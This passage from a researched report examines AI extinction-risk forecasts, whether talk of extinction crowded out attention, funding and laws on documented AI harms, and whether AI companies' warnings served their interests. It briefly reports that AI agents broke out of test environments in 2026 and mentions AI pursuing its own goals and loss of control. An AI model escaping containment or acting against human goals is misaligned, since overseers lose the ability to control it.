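Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good forecasting record may not be a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting one kind of event may not apply to another. Someone who is brilliant at predicting elections, for example, has no special authority on alien landings. They also made a statistical objection, which they illustrated with two imaginary forecasters.

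Two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so its forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. How many questions must they answer before F has a 95% chance of getting the better average score?

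A forecast's score depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better.

If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, it does not happen in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in each of those F beats G by 0.009 on the logarithmic score. In the remaining case F loses by 2.3. F therefore gains less than 0.007 on average, and one event that happens can cancel the gains from 250 that don't.

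Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that it would take around a hundred million questions to tell forecasters F and G apart with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They concluded that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". But nearly all of the difficulty arises because F and G answer different questions in their calculation.

With a normal approximation, which treats the average score as following a bell curve, the number of questions is

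N = 1.645² × V ÷ d²

Here d is F's average advantage per question, V is the variance of the difference between their scores on a question (a measure of how much luck affects the difference), and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance.

For the logarithmic score, d is only 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025, because F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. The variance of one forecaster's score is 1/4. When the two forecasters answer different questions, their scores are independent and the variances add up, so V is 1/2 and N is about 2.2 billion questions each. For the Brier score, d is 0.01³ ÷ 3, the variance of one score is 7/180, and N is about 1.9 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's totals are somewhat lower, mainly because they left out constant factors.

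Now suppose that F and G answer the same questions, as people in forecasting tournaments usually do. On 99% of the questions they give the same forecast and get the same score, so luck on those questions cancels out:

| Questions | d (logarithmic) | V (logarithmic) | N (logarithmic) | N (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G | 0.000025 | 0.5 | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same for both | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
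| Same for both, every true probability below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1,080 | 810 |

The bottom row describes a contest made up entirely of rare events. Its totals are rough because only about five events in 1,000 would happen, and a bell curve fits such small counts badly. The exact number of questions required may be a few hundred higher, but it is far below a billion.

The bias is therefore detectable in principle. An even simpler check is to collect the events that a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If there are 300 unrelated events and none has happened, the forecaster's estimates are probably too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

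The test is still demanding in practice. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and most were not about rare events. Smaller probabilities also require more questions. If G's floor were one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the best design would need about 108,000. A forecaster who passed would have shown skill at predicting rare events such as bank failures or volcanic eruptions, and that skill may not carry over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about track records therefore still stands, but it depends on the lack of a reference class, and the statistics add little support.

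### Reasons to suspect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the published figures were probably too high. They argued that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier for them to imagine AI ending it. In the AI safety community, they wrote, a high p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, has become a sign of commitment. They added that forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged reasons for bias in the other direction but left them out because, in their view, people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

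They also blamed the scoring rules for high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a high forecast can accurately reflect what the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% does best by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale but is also the probability those beliefs imply.

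The tournament could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant events it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that future participants would start from the published medians, which would make the estimates converge without new evidence.

They were most concerned about how people use extinction probabilities. Like Müller and Spielkamp, they objected to calculations in which an almost infinite loss outweighs everything else. But they thought a 1% risk could seem to justify halting AI development even when multiplied only by the billions of people now alive.

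*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) contains a calculation with the same structure. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but nobody knows how to tell whether a research programme has reduced the risk by 0.1% or not at all. However, Gowers was explaining why mathematicians might choose to work on AI safety, and they don't have to justify that choice to the public the way a government has to justify a ban.

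### Replies to the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One of the first objections from readers was that if nobody can estimate the risk, they could not know what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. Their point about the burden of proof may justify refusing a ban, but it cannot support a prediction that the ban would increase the risk.

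Another reply is that a government's decisions can imply a probability of extinction even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $8 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that the government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above one in 100,000, so a government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the "tenth" is as much a guess as the risk, or that a government may reject the rule because it can't justify the restrictions to the people affected. The second answer implies no probability, but a government can fairly give it only if it applies the same standard to other uncertain dangers.

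When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked in the essay that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a limit near 0.015%. They thought the episode showed how easily officials turn precise-looking numbers back into vague feelings.

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and then joined the forecasting site Metaculus, defended numbers for almost the opposite reason. Hickman argued that numbers make disagreements visible, while words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the first person's estimate would rise to one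 in a thousand, but the second's would rise only to 10.2%, because that person had already expected such an attack. The changes show what each person expected in the years before any catastrophe, and a policymaker can monitor events in those years.

Hickman also pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While commentators were still confidently denying that Russia would invade, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. The case shows that forecasts can help with events that seem unique, but forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from, and the forecast could be checked within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works in geopolitics. Hickman's point about clear communication is the better reply, though it supports publishing estimates with their reasons more than basing a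 law on them.

### How the same forecasters did on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
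| AI's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results count against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They had said that anyone who trusted the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering on their own subjects, and they did worse on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had also doubted that combining forecasts would make them more accurate, but taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That improvement does not make the extinction estimates reliable, because a median cannot remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone here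 had expected slower progress.

The results support their central point. People who did well on the short-term questions were as worried about extinction as people who did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-term accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple forecast that things would stay as they were.

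The superforecasters have since raised their estimate of AI's importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 was 7.89 on a ten-point scale, up from 7.50 nine months earlier. That was twice the increase among experts. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. So forecasters do change their views about how powerful AI will become in response to evidence, and any estimate of extinction risk depends partly on those views.

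### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates still differ, partly because they cover different outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so these figures are not comparable with the 3% and 0.38% from 2022. In MIT's 2025 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage.

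Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what they are asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a similar question before the event, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap partly to selection in who attends such events, along with differences in wording and two years of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor described this kind of selection, although an audience at a public event is a much more extreme case than a survey of researchers.

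Personal estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 10% to 25% for Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% for AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected to the authority that an extinction probability gives a warning. Shendruk's example was a post by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10%. A few lines later, Shendruk misstated the deadline as 2030.

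The most useful of the newer results may be the fivefold difference between the experts' estimates under slow and rapid progress. It shows that their concern depends heavily on the pace of progress, which governments can observe within a few years, though it doesn't make either estimate reliable.

### Policies that do not need a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor still called for government policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They later developed this idea into a case for resilience. They also wanted governments to respond faster to new evidence. They thought forecasts could help if forecasters predicted AI's performance on realistic tasks, its effects on jobs or military spending on it, and published their methods and evidence with the results.

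In examples quoted by Understanding AI, the book recommends that governments tighten security at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and continue to regulate the components needed to engineer them. A laboratory can leak a virus without AI, so an official who puts the risk from AI at 0.01% and one who puts it at 10% can both support these measures. Understanding AI adds that operators should keep the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, which would also protect them from human attackers.

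They ruled out restricting AI development. A reader asked whether a good policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high, and their examples only partly meet that standard. Better laboratory security would make an engineered pandemic less likely, whether a person or an AI designed the virus. It would do little about an AI system that copied itself to computers its developer did not control. An official who thinks that danger is serious will want to go further, and will then need at least a rough judgment of how likely it is.

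## 2023 to 2026: what happened to attention, money and law

We can study whether talk of extinction drew attention, money or legislation away from documented harms without settling how likely extinction is. In 2024, Häggström found only preliminary studies of this question. Since then, researchers have run large experiments and counted news stories, and legislators have passed enough laws to compare.

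### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out happens when more attention or resources for one problem cause another to get less. A smaller share of a growing total is not enough to show this, and even a fall in the amount may have another cause. Showing that talk of extinction crowded out other problems requires comparing the attention and resources they received with what they would have received without it.

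Suppose a state passed 10 laws on documented harms from AI in the two years before extinction became a popular topic. In the next two years, it passed 15 such laws, plus 5 on catastrophic risks. The share of its AI laws that addressed documented harms fell from 100% to 75%, although the number rose by half. If similar states where nobody discussed extinction each went from 10 laws on documented harms to 20, the discussion may have prevented five such laws in the first state, but if they went from 10 to 12, it may have led to three more.

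Real data rarely include such a comparison, especially because ChatGPT had raised interest in AI everywhere shortly before the 2023 warnings. Researchers can avoid this problem by running an experiment in which they choose at random who hears a warning.

### Three experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

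Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The first two experiments also measured other responses, such as willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main effects of the headlines about existential risk were:

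| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | February | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
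| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and a few would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

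The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also went up, though only one increase was statistically significant. The exception was the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance. It did not reappear in June, when the estimate was +0.11 and the figures imply a 95% range from about −0.2 to +0.4, making a fall as large as May's unlikely.

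Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that people are "much more worried about present risks". The ratings don't quite show that, because people can worry most about a disaster they think is unlikely.

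The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the control group read no headlines, so the experiments tested the effect of adding a story about extinction, not of replacing a story about a documented harm with one. Participants could also give both dangers a 10, whereas editors, foundations and legislators have to choose between them.

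*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### How much of the news was about extinction

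To see what editors chose, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into several:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
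|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. If the number of articles was fixed and every one that mentioned existential risk replaced one about something else, then without them there would have been about 8% more articles about other harms. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower because some of those articles also covered documented harms.

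That limit is an average over almost three years, and displacement could have been much greater in the weeks around the extinction statement of May 2023. It also does not account for prominence, and a front-page story gets more attention than a short item inside. The sample left out most articles behind paywalls. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, although the researchers kept only the six categories where it found at least 70% of the relevant cases.

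*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related analysis by the same team, covered 12,385 articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of US articles. The category that includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control appeared in 20.0%, but it also covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Within that category, right-leaning US outlets wrote more about annihilation, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable products.

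Neither analysis shows whether coverage of documented harms rose or fell when talk of extinction increased. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) does compare opinion pieces and other argumentative texts from Sweden before and after ChatGPT's release. Emphasis on short-term risks increased after the release, and long-term risks rarely appeared. This counts against any general shift towards doomsday stories, but texts that hardly discussed extinction can't show what happens when the subject dominates.

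### Searches, followers and air pollution

A late-2023 analysis of Google data compared searches before and after that spring's warnings, with the "before" period starting at ChatGPT's launch. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations and those for algorithmic bias by 0.5, while those for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

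The same analysis tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches for existential risk were one standard deviation higher, searches for copyright were 0.3 lower and those for AI ethics 0.1 lower. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, were 0.3 higher. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence in either direction, because a single event, such as a product launch or a lawsuit, can affect searches for several topics at once.

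Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster after the warnings, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan. But follower counts are a poor measure of a scarce resource like attention, because people give up nothing by following another account. Some of the new followers may also have come for the argument about extinction rather than the critics' work on bias or labour.

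Environmental policy has dealt with both present and distant harms for longer than AI policy has. Burning fossil fuels causes air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and climate change, whose worst effects are still to come. Rich countries had reduced much of their air pollution before they began to worry about the climate, and poorer countries never stopped treating dirty air as a problem. This suggests that concern about a distant danger does not have to displace concern about a present one. However, rich countries took up the two problems one after the other, whereas the debates about AI's present and distant harms developed at the same time.

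### Who paid for what

Some grants for work on documented harms grew after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years, raising DAIR's yearly funding from the foundation from about $330,000 to $550,000. Over the same period, Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten US foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme.

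These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had warned of extinction, and such a pledge can include money a foundation would have spent anyway.

Work on existential risk has also attracted a lot of money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper critical of one of the main arguments for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for such work in 2024. That date is wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the donation in 2021, and the press reported its size in 2024, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it.

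That one gift was larger than the whole of Humanity AI, so critics can fairly say that a few donors gave one side of the debate great resources. To show crowding out, they would also need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to documented harms, and there is little sign that Buterin would have spent it on addressing biased hiring software. Displacement of researchers' time is more plausible, because the two sides recruit from the same universities. A doctoral student who accepts a grant to study loss of control will probably not spend those years testing welfare algorithms. This displacement was part of Kapoor's complaint in 2023, and grant totals don't measure it.

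### The laws, sorted by harm

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first large test of whether officials had turned away from present harms. It dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Most of the main laws that followed concentrate on one kind of harm:

| Law or institution | Main concern | What it does | Delayed or weakened by the end of 2025? |
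|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Both kinds of harm | Bans uses such as social scoring; sets duties for software used in hiring, credit and policing; makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce large-scale risks | The European Commission proposed delaying the duties on hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination | Requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other essentials | Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 |
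| State deepfake laws and the federal Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images, fraud and election deception | The federal act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | No comparable delay |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Harm from companion chatbots | Requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders to children that they are talking to software | No comparable delay |
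| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; protects whistleblowers | Narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The governor negotiated a cut in the maximum fine for repeat violations, from $30 million to $3 million |

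Even the laws in the last two rows are not specifically about extinction. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack on a water system could meet that definition, and many people who dismiss the risk of extinction would also want to prevent such an attack.

Few state AI laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that US states had one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. By the end of that year, only California and New York had passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophes from the most powerful models. But a count gives a one-page resolution the same weight as a major statute,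 so it is a poor guide to how much effort legislators spent.

Migineishvili and colleagues looked more directly at what legislators and officials were thinking about. By the time of their study, 31 states had set up committees to examine AI, and 18 of the committees had published reports. The researchers compared these with academic papers in a database of AI risks:

| Risk | Share of committee reports | Share of academic papers |
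|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| AI that performs worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Of the 18 reports, 11 discussed discrimination and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. They show no sign that talk of extinction was diverting state officials from documented harms. But a report can mention discrimination without proposing much to address it, and Migineishvili and colleagues found many of the recommendations vague. Vermont's committee advised against new AI regulations for the time being.

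The same reports suggest that enthusiasm for AI may have drawn more attention away from documented harms than fear of AI did. The committees described AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside contributors, 19 of them from industry and only three from civic groups.

### Where protections were delayed or dropped

The pattern of delays could support the critics. In Europe, the duties for developers of the most powerful models began on time in August 2025, but three months later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing. Colorado delayed its AI discrimination law, while California's law on catastrophic risk from AI took effect on schedule in January 2026.

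The burden on business is a simpler explanation than distraction. SB 53 applies to a handful of rich companies, while Colorado's law covers every sizeable employer, lender or landlord that relies on AI for important decisions, which gave far more businesses a reason to object. The European Commission said that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and it wanted to reduce their costs. Laws on deepfakes and children's chatbots also address documented harms, and they passed easily. Legislators seem to have been more willing to act against harms with obvious victims and few defenders than to regulate ordinary business decisions.

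The US federal government retreated from both kinds of protection in 2025. In January President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its measures against discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models. In July the administration told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guide to AI risks. It also proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. In December Trump signed an order against state laws he considered burdensome. The order named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

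Fear of extinction probably did not cause any of this. Migineishvili and colleagues report that the Trump administration treated Biden's policies as barriers to innovation. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Britain provides a better example for the critics. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held an international summit on AI safety. Three of its four discussions of risk were about misuse of advanced models, unexpected leaps in ability and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. The government also created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would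 not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute, an official body that had grown out of concern about extreme risks, explicitly set aside a documented harm. But it also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are documented harms too. The government gave national security as its main reason, and it announced the change less than a month after Trump took office. We can't tell how much the earlier talk of extinction contributed to the decision.

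Some in Westminster did not accept the summit's priorities either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords considered fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### The surge of September 2026

Until 2026, defenders of the distraction argument could say that it had never been properly tested, because extinction had never held the public's attention for long enough. Trippenbach and colleagues observed in November 2025 that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't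 care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". It had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Similar posts by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, had drawn 6.1 million and about 1 million. Coxon's post followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed the warning.

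The polls show no sign that worry about other harms then fell, as it should have if public concern were a fixed quantity. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had changed little since March. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

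In October, ABC News reported what share of Americans saw a "high risk" of various outcomes from the growth of AI:

| Outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
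| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Extinction still came last six weeks after the surge began. The groups most worried about extinction were also the most worried about inequality, which suggests that one concern doesn't displace the other. Group averages can't prove that the same individuals hold both views, but the change over time supports the same conclusion. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

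Worry about jobs was growing before Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 24% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned in May 2023 that AI may make their own job obsolete. The share was 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. In August, McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also described rising concern among the young. During the surge, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found Americans worried about losing jobs to AI and in favour of slowing its development but not stopping it.

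Documented harms may even have helped the warning spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that opposition to data centres was barely noticeable when Leike resigned but became a majority view in February and March 2026, as people worried about electricity bills and other local effects. In the first quarter of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People who already distrusted AI companies had less reason to dismiss an insider who called them reckless.

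This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Sharma's warning appeared just as opinion was turning and received little attention. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge how likely extinction is from the size of Coxon's audience.

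Opposition to data centres did not fade after the surge. Shortly before it, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing. In October, ABC News found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new ones, and even more opposed them in their own communities. The questions differ too much to measure a small change, but a collapse in opposition would probably have been visible.

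The effect on politicians' time is harder to judge. Within two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senators could not use time spent at that briefing for hearings on hiring software, though nobody knows whether they would have held any. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so 2027 will be the first full year of bills written after the surge.

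## 2023 to 2026: whether warnings served companies and campaigners

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, the warning may also benefit the company. Critics usually give three reasons. The warning advertises the company's products, since only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. It gives the company an excuse to keep its models closed, so that customers must pay for access instead of running a free copy. And it encourages governments to write rules that only large firms can afford to follow. That would be an example of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

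Each supposed benefit predicts a different kind of lobbying:

| Supposed benefit | What a company seeking it should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Talk freely about danger but resist rules that delay its products | The company accepts binding limits or gives up sales |
| Closed models | Support restrictions on publishing model weights | Firms with closed models oppose such restrictions |
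| Rules that only large firms can meet | Support costly duties with few exemptions for small firms | The company opposes costly duties or supports exemptions |

A company that warns about AI only for publicity can be expected to oppose a law that is expensive to comply with, while one that wants to shut out rivals would support it. Critics who accuse the same company of both motives therefore need to say which kind of law it wants.

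Even a proven motive would not show that a warning is false, but it is a reason to give a company's word less weight and to read its draft laws more closely than its essays. A useful check is whether people without that motive give the same warning. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed both of the 2023 documents, and Anthropic's sales cannot explain why.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Licensing is a common way to keep out competitors, so the request fitted the capture theory. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents suggesting that the company had sought weaker rules in Europe, which did not fit the theory as well.

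The draft AI Act put strict duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly told European officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 did not belong in that category. In a seven-page paper that September, it opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions that a person would check.

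OpenAI got much of what it had lobbied for. The version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it gave the most powerful ones a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so we can't tell how much influence OpenAI had.

A company trying to burden its rivals would not normally ask to be exempted from the strictest rules. But large firms can also benefit by moving duties onto their customers, as Microsoft and Google proposed. Suppose a start-up builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-3. If only the start-up has to prove that the tool is safe, it must answer for a model whose training data it has never seen.

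The dates complicate the charge of hypocrisy, because OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT and before Altman toured the world calling for regulation. However, Altman was still criticising the Act in May 2023, when he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had since changed a great deal. OpenAI later described itself in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* as actively involved in putting the law into effect.

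This is good evidence that a company can call for regulation of future AI while resisting duties on present uses. Perrigo reports that OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were enough and that the wording was too broad, so this is not evidence that it used fear of extinction to win those changes.

### California's SB 1047

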